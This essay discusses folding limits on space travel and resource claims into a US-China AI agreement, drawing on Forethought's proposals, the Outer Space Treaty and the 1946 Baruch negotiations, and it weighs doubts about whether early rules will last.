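Governments might reach an agreement on AI sooner than a new treaty on space, because AI already worries them. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI. Washington called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Americans also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The talks are far from a treaty, but they bring together the two countries with the most to bargain with while each still has a chance of winning.

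Forethought proposes that new laws and treaties include a clause on travel beyond the Solar System. The clause would make such journeys, and any claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement, or would allow them only for verified scientific purposes. Forethought thinks governments could add it without much pushback. It points out that the Outer Space Treaty refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies" as if the other bodies were an afterthought, although they contain vastly more resources. Wording that seems minor when governments sign a treaty may therefore matter a great deal later.

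The clause would be easy to add partly because it would not restrict anything that anyone plans to do soon. The space resources that would first affect the balance of power on Earth are the asteroids and sunlight near the Sun. A clause limiting their use would meet far more resistance, since American policy allows companies to extract space resources.

There are practical reasons to put such limits in an agreement on AI rather than in a separate space treaty:

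- Inspectors who tracked chips and data centres could also produce evidence that an intelligence explosion had begun.
- A country that was behind in AI could accept the other's lead in return for a fixed share of space.
- The limits would be in force before date A if the rest of the agreement was.

Adding subjects can also make an agreement harder to reach. Baruch told the commission that a country giving up its bombs would need guarantees against biological and gas weapons too, and perhaps against war itself. Molotov meanwhile planned a Soviet proposal for universal arms reduction. By the end of 1946, the two sides had several subjects to disagree about besides the bomb. A short clause on space would give negotiators less to disagree about than a full code of property rights.

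Some doubt that rules written before advanced AI will matter much. A dominant actor could ignore them, and AI systems far better than human lawyers might soon make the details look crude. Even some researchers who want to work on space governance accept that specific regulations from this period may have little effect, especially in the worst cases. 80,000 Hours considers it far from certain that decisions in the next few decades will predictably shape how space is governed in the long run.

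*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that some choices cannot wait for better advice and that early norms can last, as the Outer Space Treaty has for nearly 60 years with little change. The paper expects major new agreements on space by around 2027. 80,000 Hours also cites the US Constitution, which has survived as the country's population has grown more than a hundredfold. But the Constitution lasted among people who could still resist a government that broke it, so the comparison is much less reassuring for a world with one dominant actor.

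The sceptics are probably right about detailed rules for dividing asteroids, because those rules would depend on the winner's goodwill. Their objection is weaker against measures that affect who becomes dominant or how many countries keep the means to resist. Early rules might also help if the winner is generous. Forethought suggests that public discussion now could set the defaults for later negotiations, and a leader willing to share would find it easier to follow a scheme that other governments had already accepted than to invent one.
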